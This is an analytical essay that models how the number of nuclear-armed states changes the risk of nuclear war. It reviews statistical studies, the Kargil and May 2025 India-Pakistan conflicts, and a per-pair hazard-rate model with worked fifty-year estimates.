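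A theory that predicts only that states become more careful when another state arms doesn't show whether the total risk of deliberate nuclear war rises or falls, because that depends on how much more careful they become. Suppose, purely as an example, that nine states each have a 0.1% chance per year of deliberately starting a nuclear war, for a total of about 0.9%. A tenth state then arms and poses the same risk as each of the others. If the extra care lowers each state's chance to 0.095%, the total rises to about 0.95%. If it lowers each chance to 0.085%, the total falls to about 0.85%. Each state's chance must fall by more than 10% for the total to fall.

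Brito and Intriligator think most models in economics and political science cannot provide such numbers, and they advise caution about the whole formal debate. In agreement with Sagan, they also think accidents and other inadvertent behaviour probably matter more than deliberate decisions. This affects how a risk estimate should treat a new state. Deliberate war requires an opponent, so its risk depends on pairs of states. But an accident can start with a single state's faulty radar or unstable warhead, so part of the accident risk grows with the number of states.

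### What the statistics show

No nuclear-armed state has ever attacked another with nuclear weapons, so researchers have no cases to count. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) uses data for 1954 to 2010 that contain 1,115 pair-years, each covering one pair of nuclear-armed states for one year. Even if every pair carried the same risk, the absence of nuclear use in those pair-years could not rule out a risk of up to about 0.27% a year for each pair, at the 95% confidence level.

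Most studies therefore look at conventional wars and at militarised disputes, a broader category that also includes threats, shows of force and smaller uses of force. They usually compare pairs of states by whether both, one or neither has nuclear weapons.

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) examined all pairs of states in the world and found that disputes and wars were more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war dropped steeply, but the states seemed to take more risks in smaller disputes. Rauchhaus saw this as support for the stability-instability paradox, the idea that two states may feel freer to fight small wars if they are confident that neither will start a nuclear one.

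Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, note that earlier work implied that nuclear-armed pairs of states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than ordinary pairs. That reduction is implausibly large. If an ordinary pair had a 1% chance of war each year, today's 36 nuclear-armed pairs would together fight about one war every 7.5 million years, yet India and Pakistan fought one in 1999. Bell and Miller (2013), in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing*, attribute the overestimate to a computational error. Regression models can easily produce figures this extreme when one group has few or no wars.

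Using different methods, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs, nor significantly more or less prone to smaller conflicts. This does not prove that nuclear weapons have no effect, because there have been so few wars between nuclear-armed states that even a large effect might not be statistically significant. When only one state in a pair was nuclear-armed, they found more low-level conflict but not more war. They think this is because states expand their interests after getting the bomb.

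Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed their data and argued that this result depends on including every pair of states and treating them as broadly comparable. When Suh used methods that allow for differences between pairs, the evidence that nuclear weapons make states more aggressive became much weaker. The evidence that other states were less likely to target nuclear-armed ones in disputes held up better.

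Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, reached a similar conclusion after studying all international crises between 1945 and 2000. Opponents of nuclear-armed states were more reluctant to use violence, but nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. States that were still developing nuclear weapons had more crises, which fits Sagan's concern about the years before a new arsenal is ready.

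*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, a draft paper by Kroenig and Trager (2015), compares pairs of nuclear-armed states only with one another. The sample covers 624 pair-years from 1950 to 1992, with 46 militarised disputes. Kroenig and Trager call a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver a nuclear weapon to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a dispute in 10% of years and unstable pairs in 4%. They explain the difference by arguing that if either state could gain by striking first, both know that a conventional war would probably turn nuclear, so neither starts one.

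After controlling for distance, trade, military power and democracy, Kroenig and Trager report that moving from instability to stability raises the chance of a dispute by 952%. This is a rise from 0.05% to 0.5% a year for a hypothetical pair of states that is average in every other respect, and the confidence intervals are wide enough to overlap. The raw difference, a factor of about two and a half, is easier to trust, but it may partly reflect existing hostility, because states tend to build missiles that can reach their enemies. Kroenig and Trager tried to rule this out by excluding the main pairs of nuclear rivals, the United States with the Soviet Union and India with Pakistan, and still found a positive effect.

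Nuclear-armed states may also shift some of their conflict with each other into indirect forms, such as backing opposite sides in another country's war. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier results were mixed because researchers overlooked indirect conflict. They find that nuclear-armed pairs are significantly more likely to engage in it. Researchers who study only direct wars could therefore conclude that two states are at peace when the states have changed how they fight.

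### Why the studies disagree

These studies measure different outcomes, so some of their findings are compatible. Nuclear weapons could discourage attacks on their owner without reducing the number of crises. Deciding which pairs of states to compare is harder. Bailo and Goldsmith point out that a study of all pairs gives France and the United Kingdom the same weight as the United States and the Soviet Union. It also uses pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey as evidence of how India and Pakistan would have behaved without the bomb.

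The table uses their index of conflict, on which higher numbers mean more serious conflict. The Soviet rows include Russia after 1991.

| Pair or group, 1954–2010 | Pair-years | Average conflict level |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 21 | 3.54 |
| United States and China | 47 | 1.09 |
| United States and Soviet Union | 57 | 1.00 |
| United States and Pakistan | 21 | 0.93 |
| Soviet Union and China | 47 | 0.80 |
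| All 44 nuclear-armed pairs | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| All 1,627 mixed pairs | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| All 13,813 pairs without nuclear weapons | 513,622 | 0.01 |

Nuclear-armed pairs had far more conflict on average than the other pairs, but the five pairs listed separately account for about 86% of the conflict among nuclear-armed pairs and 17% of the pair-years. Without those five, the average for nuclear-armed pairs would be about 0.04, the same as for mixed pairs. Twenty-five of the 44 pairs had no recorded conflict.

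The direction of causation is also uncertain. India and Pakistan had fought three wars by the end of 1971, before either had a usable nuclear weapon. Their hostility gave both a reason to arm, so in a simple comparison with friendlier pairs of states, some of the conflict that led to the weapons would look like an effect of them.

Bailo and Goldsmith use synthetic controls, which make a fairer comparison than pooling all the world's pairs of countries. For India and Pakistan, they combine other pairs into a weighted average that resembles the two countries' record before both were nuclear-armed. They use the later record of those pairs, weighted the same way, to estimate what would have happened without the weapons. They do the same for China and India, and for North Korea and the United States. Only one of the three cases fits the expectation that conflict rises when both sides are nuclear-armed,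 and three cases are too few to support a general rule.

### Kargil and May 2025

In early 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied mountain positions near the Indian town of Kargil. India discovered them in May and drove them back by late July with infantry, artillery and aircraft. More than a thousand people died, enough to meet the usual definition of a war. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Sagan writes in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* that Pakistan claimed six explosions, five to match India's tests that year and one to answer India's 1974 test.

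India limited the war by keeping its troops and aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control, although crossing it would have made it easier to cut off the Pakistani positions. Bailo and Goldsmith quote two scholars who explain this restraint differently. Šumit Ganguly infers that India mainly feared nuclear escalation, because public anger and an approaching election should have pushed its government towards a wider war. Paul Kapur cites the Indian army chief at the time, V. P. Malik, who said that political leaders wanted international support. Nobody has produced evidence that clearly favours one explanation over the other.

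Optimists can see Kargil as a war that nuclear weapons kept small, while pessimists can argue that the weapons helped to start it, if Pakistan expected its arsenal to protect it from a full Indian response. The political scientist Robert Powell has modelled how nuclear weapons could encourage such an attack. In his model, using more conventional force improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of nuclear war. The stronger state may therefore hold back, which makes a small attack more attractive to the weaker one. The weaker state thus benefits from the danger of escalation, which is almost the reverse of Kroenig and Trager's explanation, where it benefits from the absence of that danger.

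The fighting in 2025 began after gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it described as militant sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two countries then attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones, and Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, where the Pakistani army has its headquarters. A ceasefire began on 10 May.

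Bunn calls this conflict between India and Pakistan the first large-scale air combat between nuclear-armed states, and says the strikes were the deepest in fifty years. Neither side invaded with ground troops or used a nuclear weapon, and by most counts far fewer people died than at Kargil. Optimists would stress that the two enemies stopped fighting after four days, while pessimists would stress that India attacked targets well inside Pakistan, which it had avoided doing in 1999. Strikes on air bases are especially dangerous because the other side may mistake them for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before losing them.

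In both cases, India and Pakistan fought seriously despite having nuclear weapons, but neither used them. This counts against the strongest forms of both arguments. Two conflicts are too few to show how likely nuclear use would be in a third, but they suggest that analysts should estimate the chance of fighting separately from the chance that fighting becomes nuclear. Nuclear weapons could make fighting more likely while fear of escalation keeps the chance of nuclear use in any given conflict low.

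### Different kinds of pairs, and older and newer ones

When a state acquires nuclear weapons, the effect on the risk of nuclear use between it and another state depends on whether the other state already has them. If Iran built a bomb, the risk between it and Israel or the United States, which are both nuclear-armed, could fall if fear of retaliation restrained both sides, or rise through accidents and false alarms. The risk between Iran and Saudi Arabia could only rise, because neither state now has nuclear weapons of its own to use against the other. A new nuclear-armed state can therefore reduce the overall risk of nuclear use only if it makes existing nuclear-armed states less likely to use their weapons, by enough to offset the risk that it uses its own.

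The risk in a pair of states may also change over time. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, Horowitz (2009) found that new nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to respond to a military challenge with force or threats, and that their opponents were more likely to respond the same way to challenges from them. The effect reversed the longer states had possessed the weapons, possibly because governments gradually learn what their weapons can and cannot achieve.

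Fewer disputes do not necessarily mean a lower risk of nuclear war, and some pairs of nuclear-armed states do not become calmer over time. India and Pakistan had probably both been nuclear-armed for about nine years during the 1999 Kargil war and for about 35 years in May 2025, when they struck much deeper into each other's territory. A state that begins with a few unassembled bombs may also later put missiles on alert, which makes an accident more likely.

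The average pair of nuclear-armed states has existed for about 45 years, compared with about 18 years at the end of 1980, counting from when both states probably first had usable weapons. No new pair has formed since 2006. A tenth nuclear-armed state would create nine pairs with no experience. If new pairs are more dangerous, as Horowitz's results suggest, an analyst who assumed that they carried the same risk as today's pairs would underestimate the danger in their first years. If accidents become likely only once a state deploys assembled weapons, the analyst might overestimate the danger at first and underestimate it later.

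## Putting a changing number of states into a risk model

Most published estimates of the chance of nuclear war do not include the number of nuclear-armed states as a variable. Analysts have usually modelled one pair, the United States and Russia, or estimated a single rate of nuclear war for the whole world and held it constant. If they instead give each pair of nuclear-armed states its own rate and add the rates, the total can change whenever a state arms or disarms.

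### Models of one pair

In 2008 Hellman published *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, apparently the first attempt to calculate how often deterrence would fail. He followed a single route to full-scale war between the United States and Russia, a crisis over Cuba like the one in 1962. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his students at Stanford University, explains the calculation in four steps:

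yearly rate = (rate of events that could start a crisis) × (chance that such an event does start one) × (chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use) × (chance that nuclear use becomes full-scale war)

Hellman found three events in fifty years that could have started a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, a rate of 6% a year. They were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the deployment in Turkey led to a crisis, so he put the probability of the second step at one third. There are no historical frequencies for the last two steps, so he gave each a range of 10% to 50%. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.02% a year with the low values and 0.5% with the high values.

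The result depends heavily on those two ranges. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the chance of war in 1962 at about 1%. Hellman discounted this estimate because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and hardly considered that Soviet troops on the island might have battlefield nuclear weapons. If he had used Bundy's 1% as the low value for the third step, the bottom of his range would have been 0.002%. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) adds that he should arguably have used ranges for the first two steps as well, since three events are a very small sample.

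Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it excludes all other causes of nuclear war. It also excludes all other nuclear-armed states, so the result would be the same however many there were.

Hellman's later, broader estimate, in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), is about 1% a year. He settled on it because he judged 10% too high and 0.1% too low. He treats the rate as constant, but the number of nuclear-armed states rose from four to nine over the sixty years he draws on, so his 1% is at best an average for that period.

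*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) studies a different danger between the same two countries, that one mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. The paper uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would produce an accident. For this accident to happen, the false alarm has to seem serious enough to reach the country's leader, who then has to order a launch before anyone discovers the mistake.

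Their alarm data come from American warning systems between 1977 and 1983, which produced 43 to 255 low-level alarms a year and either none or two that were more serious. Nobody has launched in response to a false alarm, so they use a wide probability distribution for that step. After 10,000 runs with different values, the median estimate was 0.9% a year and the mean 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%.

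Barrett and colleagues assume that Russian warning systems behave much like American ones, and that alarms are as frequent now as they were around 1980, when there were six or seven nuclear-armed states. More nuclear-armed states could mean more missile tests that radar crews might misread, and more crises during which they might do so, but the model cannot represent either effect.

Graves uses a constant rate, although he writes that a model with constant or declining risk is "probably wrong" because nuclear weapons are still spreading. He uses two near misses, the Cuban missile crisis and a Soviet false alarm in 1983, to calculate that such incidents occur once every 57 years on average. He gives each incident a roughly 30% to 60% chance of causing a nuclear war. He reports an 11% chance of war over 40 years, but combining his incident rate with that range in the usual way gives about 27%.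 He suggests that later work could let the rate rise and fall over time.

### Models of the whole world

Baum and colleagues try to cover every way a nuclear war could begin. They describe 14 scenarios. In six, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack and strikes first. The trouble begins with a conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis, and it escalates either on purpose or by mistake. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has already happened, because of a false alarm or because a terrorist, a rogue officer or an accident has set off a weapon. The total rate is

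λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

where λ_T is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke a first strike, P_T is the chance that such a threat does provoke one, λ_F is the yearly rate of false beliefs about an attack, and P_F is the chance that such a belief leads to a launch.

They also collected 60 historical incidents, from the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. But they gave no probability of nuclear war, because historians disagree about how close the incidents came to causing one, and filling in the numbers would take "considerable guesswork".

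Of the published models, theirs could most easily accommodate a changing number of states. It gives each state its own inclination to use nuclear weapons and its own threshold for doing so, and both can change over time. It doesn't specify how many states to include. Baum and colleagues list projecting future proliferation and disarmament among the tasks for later research.

A survey can estimate the risk without specifying a model. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with very accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year if spread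 evenly over the years to 2045. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

Each person judged privately how the number of nuclear-armed states affects this estimate, but their answers about Iran show part of that judgement. The median expert put the chance of Iran acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030 at 25%, and would raise the forecast of catastrophe by half if it happened. The median superforecaster put the chance at 30% and would raise the forecast by a fifth. They gave these answers in spring 2024, before the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites.

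Suppose one person held all the median expert views, with a forecast of 5%, a 25% chance that Iran acquires nuclear weapons, and a forecast of 7.5% if it does. To be consistent, that person's forecast if Iran does not acquire them must be about 4.2%. The 5% therefore already includes some risk from proliferation, and an analyst who raised it to allow for a tenth nuclear-armed state would count part of that risk twice.

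| Estimate | Outcome covered | Yearly chance | Treatment of the number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale US–Russian war after a Cuban crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% | One fixed pair |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.9% (median), 2% (mean) | One fixed pair |
| Graves | Nuclear war after an incident like those of 1962 and 1983 | About 0.3%, from his reported 11% | Absent |
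| Baum and colleagues | Any nuclear attack by one state on another | None given | States can differ, but their number is left open |
| Williams and colleagues | More than 10 million deaths | About 0.25% (experts), 0.05% (superforecasters) | Hidden in each person's forecast |

The yearly chances in the table are for different events, so it is partly a coincidence that they are close. A false alarm that leads to a launch is only one cause of nuclear war, yet the median for that cause is higher than the experts' figure for a catastrophe from any cause.

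### A separate rate for every pair

To make the number of states explicit, replace the single constant rate with a sum over pairs:

H(t) = Σ h_ij(t)

P = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ H(t) dt)

Here i and j are any two nuclear-armed states, and t is the time in years since the start of the period. The hazard rate h_ij(t) is the yearly rate at which nuclear war would break out between i and j at time t, given that no nuclear war between nuclear-armed states has broken out before then. Σ adds up these rates over every pair that exists at time t, counting each pair once, to give the total rate H(t).

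P is the chance of at least one nuclear war between nuclear-armed states during a period of length T. The integral, ∫, adds up the total rate from time 0 to T, and exp(−x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x.

If H is 0.5% a year for ten years and 1% a year for the next ten, the integral is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and P is 13.9%. If H never changes, the integral is H multiplied by T, and the formula becomes the constant-rate one that Baum and colleagues use. The constant-rate formula gives almost the same answers as multiplying yearly chances of survival together.

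When a state arms, the sum gains one term for each state already armed. When a state disarms, the sum loses its terms.

Barrett and colleagues add rates in this way for the false alarms of two countries. The same rule works for pairs, provided that each rate reflects everything that has happened up to that moment, including events involving other pairs. For example, a missile defence system built against North Korea could raise the rate for the United States and China, and h_ij(t) would have to include that increase. Hellman points out that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would make one between the United States and Russia or China more likely. This affects how far a nuclear war might spread but does not change P, because P only concerns whether a first war happens.

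A new state can also change the rates of existing pairs. If all pairs had the same rate and that rate stayed constant, a tenth state would raise the total by 25%. For the total to fall, the tenth state's arrival would have to bring the rate for all pairs, including the new ones, more than 20% below today's rate.

The sum leaves out nuclear attacks on states without nuclear weapons, which Baum and colleagues include. It is also a poor fit for accidents that begin within a single state. An analyst can cover both by adding a second sum with one term for each state.

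### What the past record allows

The table counts pair-years (one pair of nuclear-armed states for one year) from the first Soviet test, which created the first pair, to early December 2026. It dates each state's entry by its first nuclear test and uses the 1979 Vela flash for Israel.

| Period begins with | States | Pairs | Years | Pair-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, August 1949 | 2 | 1 | 3.1 | 3 |
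| United Kingdom, October 1952 | 3 | 3 | 7.4 | 22 |
| France, February 1960 | 4 | 6 | 4.7 | 28 |
| China, October 1964 | 5 | 10 | 9.6 | 96 |
| India, May 1974 | 6 | 15 | 5.3 | 80 |
| Israel, September 1979 | 7 | 21 | 18.7 | 392 |
| Pakistan, May 1998 | 8 | 28 | 8.4 | 234 |
| North Korea, October 2006 | 9 | 36 | 20.2 | 726 |
| Total | | | 77.3 | 1,581 |

About 46% of pair-years have come since October 2006, which is only 26% of the time covered. The period from 1949 to 1964, which includes the Cuban missile crisis and several confrontations over Berlin, accounts for about 3% of them.

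No nuclear-armed state has used nuclear weapons against another in any of these pair-years. The rule of three turns such a record into an upper limit on the rate. If a war occurs at a constant rate r per unit of exposure, the chance of seeing none in E units is exp(−rE). This chance falls to 5% when rE is about 3, so the limit is

r = 3/E

If the rate were higher, the chance of a record this uneventful would be less than 5%. Barrett and colleagues use nearly the same method to check their model. They calculate an upper limit of about 8% a year from 37 years without an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia.

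If exposure is measured in years, E is 77.3 and the limit is 3.9% a year. If it is measured in pair-years, E is 1,581 and the limit is 0.19% per pair-year, or 6.8% a year for today's 36 pairs. The same record gives a limit about three-quarters higher because much of it comes from years when fewer pairs of states could have started a war. The 77 years since 1949 equal only about 44 years at today's level of exposure.

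The actual risk could be far lower than either limit, so neither should be taken as an estimate of it. The years without nuclear war are also slightly weaker evidence of low risk than the calculation assumes because, as Baum and colleagues note, a large enough nuclear war would have left few people to study the record.

The choice of entry dates makes little difference. Dating each state's entry from when it probably first had usable weapons, and including South Africa, gives about 1,690 pair-years and a limit of 6.4%.

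The assumption that all pairs are equally dangerous matters more. It gives a year of France and the United Kingdom the same weight as a year of India and Pakistan, although five pairs account for most of the conflict among nuclear-armed states. It also treats 1962 as no more dangerous than any other year for the United States and the Soviet Union. The eight deterrence pairs add up to roughly 440 pair-years, counting the Soviet–Chinese pair from 1969. If these were the only pairs that carried risk, and the risk was the same for each, the limit would be about 5.5% a year.

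### Fifty years with nine states, or with more

An illustrative rate for future years is 0.0001 per pair-year, or one war in 10,000 pair-years. With 36 pairs, the total rate is 0.36% a year, which is a little above the experts' figure in the survey and well below Hellman's 1%. No data support this rate over one several times higher or lower.

If the number of states stays at nine for fifty years, the integral is 36 × 0.0001 × 50 = 0.18, and P is 16.5%.

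If one more state arms at the end of each decade, there are nine nuclear-armed states in the first decade, ten in the second and thirteen in the fifth. The number of pairs rises from 36 to 45, 55, 66 and then 78, for a total of 2,800 pair-years instead of 1,800. The integral is 0.28, and P is 24.4%. By the last decade the yearly rate is 0.78%, more than twice today's.

Counting all possible pairs probably exaggerates the growth, since most new states would have only one or two nuclear-armed enemies. If the calculation starts instead from the eight deterrence pairs, each needs a rate of 0.00045 a year to keep the total at 0.36%. P is then 23.7% if every new state adds two deterrence pairs, as Iran might, and 20.1% if every new state adds only one.

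| What happens over fifty years | Units of exposure in each decade | Integral | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine states throughout | 36, 36, 36, 36, 36 pairs | 0.180 | 16.5% |
| One more state a decade, all pairs equal | 36, 45, 55, 66, 78 pairs | 0.280 | 24.4% |
| One more state a decade, two deterrence pairs each | 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 pairs | 0.270 | 23.7% |
| One more state a decade, one deterrence pair each | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 pairs | 0.225 | 20.1% |
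| One more state a decade, all risk from single states | 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 states | 0.220 | 19.7% |

In the last row, the whole risk is proportional to the number of states, as it might be if most nuclear wars began with an accident by one state. Even then, four more states would raise the fifty-year chance of nuclear war by about three percentage points.

The two results for faster growth, 24.4% and 23.7%, are close only because a new state at first adds about a quarter to the number of pairs under either method. By the fifth decade, possible pairs have increased from 36 to 78 and deterrence pairs from 8 to 16, so both have roughly doubled.

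Disarmament lowers P. If one of the nine gave up its weapons after ten years and no other state armed, P would be 13.8%. Delaying a tenth state's arming by ten years avoids 90 pair-years, which lowers the fifty-year chance by about three-quarters of a percentage point.

Uncertainty about the rate is much larger than any of these differences. At a tenth of the illustrative rate, P is 1.8% with nine states throughout and 2.8% with one more each decade. At three times the illustrative rate, the figures are 42% and 57%. The fifty-year horizon is also a problem. Scouras considers projections of nuclear risk over a decade or more "inherently suspect", because the world changes too quickly to justify confidence in them.

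### Using the odds on each number of states

The calculations above treat the future number of states as known. A forecast gives only a probability for each possible number, so an analyst has to include those probabilities in the calculation.

Suppose the chances for some future year are 50% for nine states, 35% for ten and 15% for eleven. These are close to the odds that Metaculus forecasters gave in June 2026 for the year 2030, with all the higher numbers lumped together as eleven. The expected number of pairs is

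0.50 × 36 + 0.35 × 45 + 0.15 × 55 = 42.0

The most likely number of nuclear-armed states is nine, which gives 36 pairs. An analyst who used only that number would underestimate the expected number of pairs by 14%, because the alternatives are all higher and together are as likely as nine.

Using the average number of states works better but isn't quite right. The average is 9.65 states, and putting that into the pair formula gives 41.7 pairs. The result is too low because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of states, so a future with one extra state adds more pairs than a future with one fewer removes. If μ is the average number of states and σ² is the variance, a measure of how widely the forecast is spread, then

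expected pairs = μ(μ − 1)/2 + σ²/2

With these odds the variance is only 0.53, and the correction is about a quarter of a pair, which is negligible in a model where the rate per pair is uncertain by a factor of ten. The correction can be large over longer periods. Graves and Samuelson's 80% range for 2093 runs from nine states to 24. If those two numbers were equally likely, the average of 16.5 states would give 128 pairs, but the expected number of pairs would be 156.

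To forecast a probability over many years, the analyst should calculate the integral and P separately for each possible history of arming and disarming, then average the values of P, weighted by how likely each history is. If the number of states stayed at nine, ten or eleven for the whole fifty years, with the odds above, P would be 16.5%, 20.1% or 24.0%, and the weighted average would be 18.9%. Keeping the histories separate also shows which ones contribute most of the risk.

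### If the rate for each pair drifts

The examples hold the rate for each pair of states, h_ij, constant, but changes in doctrine, arms control or command systems can all alter it. The older models were doubtful because they made the same assumption about the overall rate.

The risk from a single pair of states could depend heavily on how they deploy their weapons. Barrett and colleagues estimate that the median risk of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if both credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have more time to check a warning.

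Williams and colleagues asked about policies as well as events. The median expert thought a secure crisis communications network linking all the nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%. Another proposal was for the five treaty nuclear-weapon states to assess the risks of artificial intelligence together and suspend the use of high-risk AI systems in nuclear command. The median expert expected this to reduce the risk by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. Doctrine seemed to matter less, since most respondents would not change their forecast at all if the United States promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

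Some of these policies would probably affect every pair, so even a modest change in the rate per pair could outweigh the effect of a new state. In the example with one more state each decade, a fall of about 1.6% a year in that rate would return P to 16.5%, as if no new state had armed. With nine states throughout, a rise of about 1.7% a year would raise P to 24.4%. Nobody can measure such a small change in the rate of an event that has never happened.

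Drift in risk from changes in doctrine and technology seriously limits what the model can predict. It is a weaker reason to leave out the number of states, because a constant total rate is even less likely than zero drift. Doctrine and technology would have to offset each new arsenal almost exactly. An analyst can track the number of states and treat drift as a separate assumption, testing a few values above and below zero.

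### If arming and war have the same causes

Hostility can lead states to build nuclear weapons and also make war between them more likely, as it did with India and Pakistan. A new arsenal may therefore coincide with a higher risk without adding to it.

Williams and colleagues warn that the changes in people's forecasts, such as the survey's 50% increase for Iran, do not measure causal effects. They give the example of an arms control agreement, which might lead someone to lower a forecast merely because it showed that relations had improved. Likewise, an expert who learned that Iran had built a bomb by 2030 might infer that diplomacy had failed and the region had become more hostile. For policies, however, the survey asked respondents to consider only what each policy would cause, so the 25% reduction for a communications network is a different kind of estimate from the increase for Iran.

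A made-up example with two equally likely futures shows how much this can matter. Over fifty years, the calm future has nine nuclear-armed states and a rate of 0.00005 per pair-year, while the tense one has eleven states and a rate of 0.00015. P is 8.6% in the calm future and 33.8% in the tense one, a difference of about 25 percentage points. If somebody had prevented the two extra states from arming in the tense future and nothing else had changed, P would still have been 23.7%, so the extra states account for only about ten of the 25 points.

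The right prediction is the average of 8.6% and 33.8%, about 21.2%, whatever causes the difference between them. An analyst who forecast the number of states and the rate separately, as if they were unrelated, would get 19.7%. The relevant figure for deciding how much to spend on preventing proliferation is the ten points.

The shared causes could also hide a benefit if new weapons deter attacks on the threatened states that build them. The sum over pairs can represent either case, but the modeler has to take the causal effect from other evidence, and the studies of conflict between nuclear-armed states disagree about it.

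### Whether a more detailed model only adds guesses

A full model for nine states would need 36 rates, one for each pair, all changing over time. There has been no nuclear war between nuclear-armed states from which to estimate any of them. Baum and colleagues gave no probabilities for their 14 scenarios for a similar reason. They also expect their list of incidents to be more complete for the United States, which is relatively open about its near misses. Using the list to set rates for each pair would therefore probably underestimate the risk between India and China, or India and Pakistan.

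More detail does not necessarily make an estimate more precise. Barrett and colleagues carefully modeled one type of war between one pair of states, and the top of their 90% range is 350 times the bottom. By 2020, Hellman had come to prefer a rough order-of-magnitude argument for estimating the risk, though he still thinks detailed analysis of possible accidents is useful for finding ways to reduce it.

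These are good reasons not to estimate 36 separate rates, but they don't apply to the simplest version of the sum, in which every pair has the same rate. Like a constant-rate model, that version has one unknown rate. Its only other input is the number of states. Anyone using a constant-rate model avoids forecasting that number only by implicitly assuming that it doesn't affect the risk or won't change.

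Extra detail is worth adding where there is some evidence for it. Using deterrence pairs instead of all pairs requires a judgement about who plans against whom, which analysts can debate using missile ranges, military doctrine and public threats. In the fifty-year example, assuming two new deterrence pairs per state instead of one raises the estimate from 20.1% to 23.7%. Giving Russia and France a different rate from Russia and the United Kingdom would also change the estimate, but nobody could say in which direction.

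## How to state the present count and a forecast separately

A risk model in which the number of nuclear-armed states changes needs a count for today and probabilities for the counts in later years. If a writer doesn't separate the two, readers cannot tell whether "ten nuclear-armed states" is the present count or a forecast.

### The present count

A sound present count gives a number, a definition, a date and a source. The figures in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) are enough for a complete sentence:

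> SIPRI's June 2026 yearbook lists nine nuclear-armed states as of January 2026, counting every state that analysts judge to have its own nuclear weapons.

The definition lets a reader see why another writer counts eight states (those with an acknowledged test) or five (the treaty's nuclear-weapon states). The sentence gives two dates because SIPRI published its January count on 8 June, and another state could have acquired nuclear weapons in between. Anyone using the count in December should add a more recent check, for example that news reports on 1 December still named the same nine states.

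The source matters more now that governments publish less. In 2013 SIPRI noted that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had recently disclosed important information about their nuclear forces. The United Kingdom has since stopped publishing the size of its stockpile, and President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would do the same.

### The forecast

A forecast needs an event, a deadline, a probability, a forecaster, the date of the forecast and a resolution rule, which says what evidence will decide whether the event happened. The Metaculus question written by NMorrison provides all six:

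On 5 June 2026, 63 Metaculus forecasters gave a 55% chance that, before 1 January 2030, credible evidence would show that a country other than today's nine nuclear-armed states had developed and tested a nuclear weapon.

Many published warnings leave out several of these parts. Just Security wrote in February 2026 that more countries were "likely to move closer to weaponization" that year. This may well be right, but it gives no probability and doesn't explain what counts as moving closer, so nobody could enter it in a risk model or score it afterwards. One reader might count a parliamentary debate in Seoul, while another might count only an enrichment plant.

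A deadline of "by 2030" could mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. At the pace implied by the 55%, the extra year would raise the chance to about 64%. *Will a new nation possess nuclear weapons by 2025?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, has "by 2025" in its title and "before 2025" in its text.

The resolution rule can matter even more. NMorrison's rule requires a test, while Manifold's also accepts the use of a nuclear weapon or an official claim to have one. The table compares both rules with a count based on possession.

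| Event | NMorrison's rule | Manifold's rule | Possession count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth state openly tests a weapon | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| A tenth state announces an untested weapon | No | Yes | 10, if the claim is credible |
| A tenth state builds a bomb in secret, as South Africa did | No | No | 10, once the evidence comes out |
| Israel admits to having weapons | No | No | 9 |
| A nuclear-armed state splits into two, both with weapons | Unclear | Unclear | 10 |

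Manifold users raised the last two cases on the site's copy of NMorrison's question. One thought Russia was very unlikely to break up into two nuclear-armed states but asked whether that would count.

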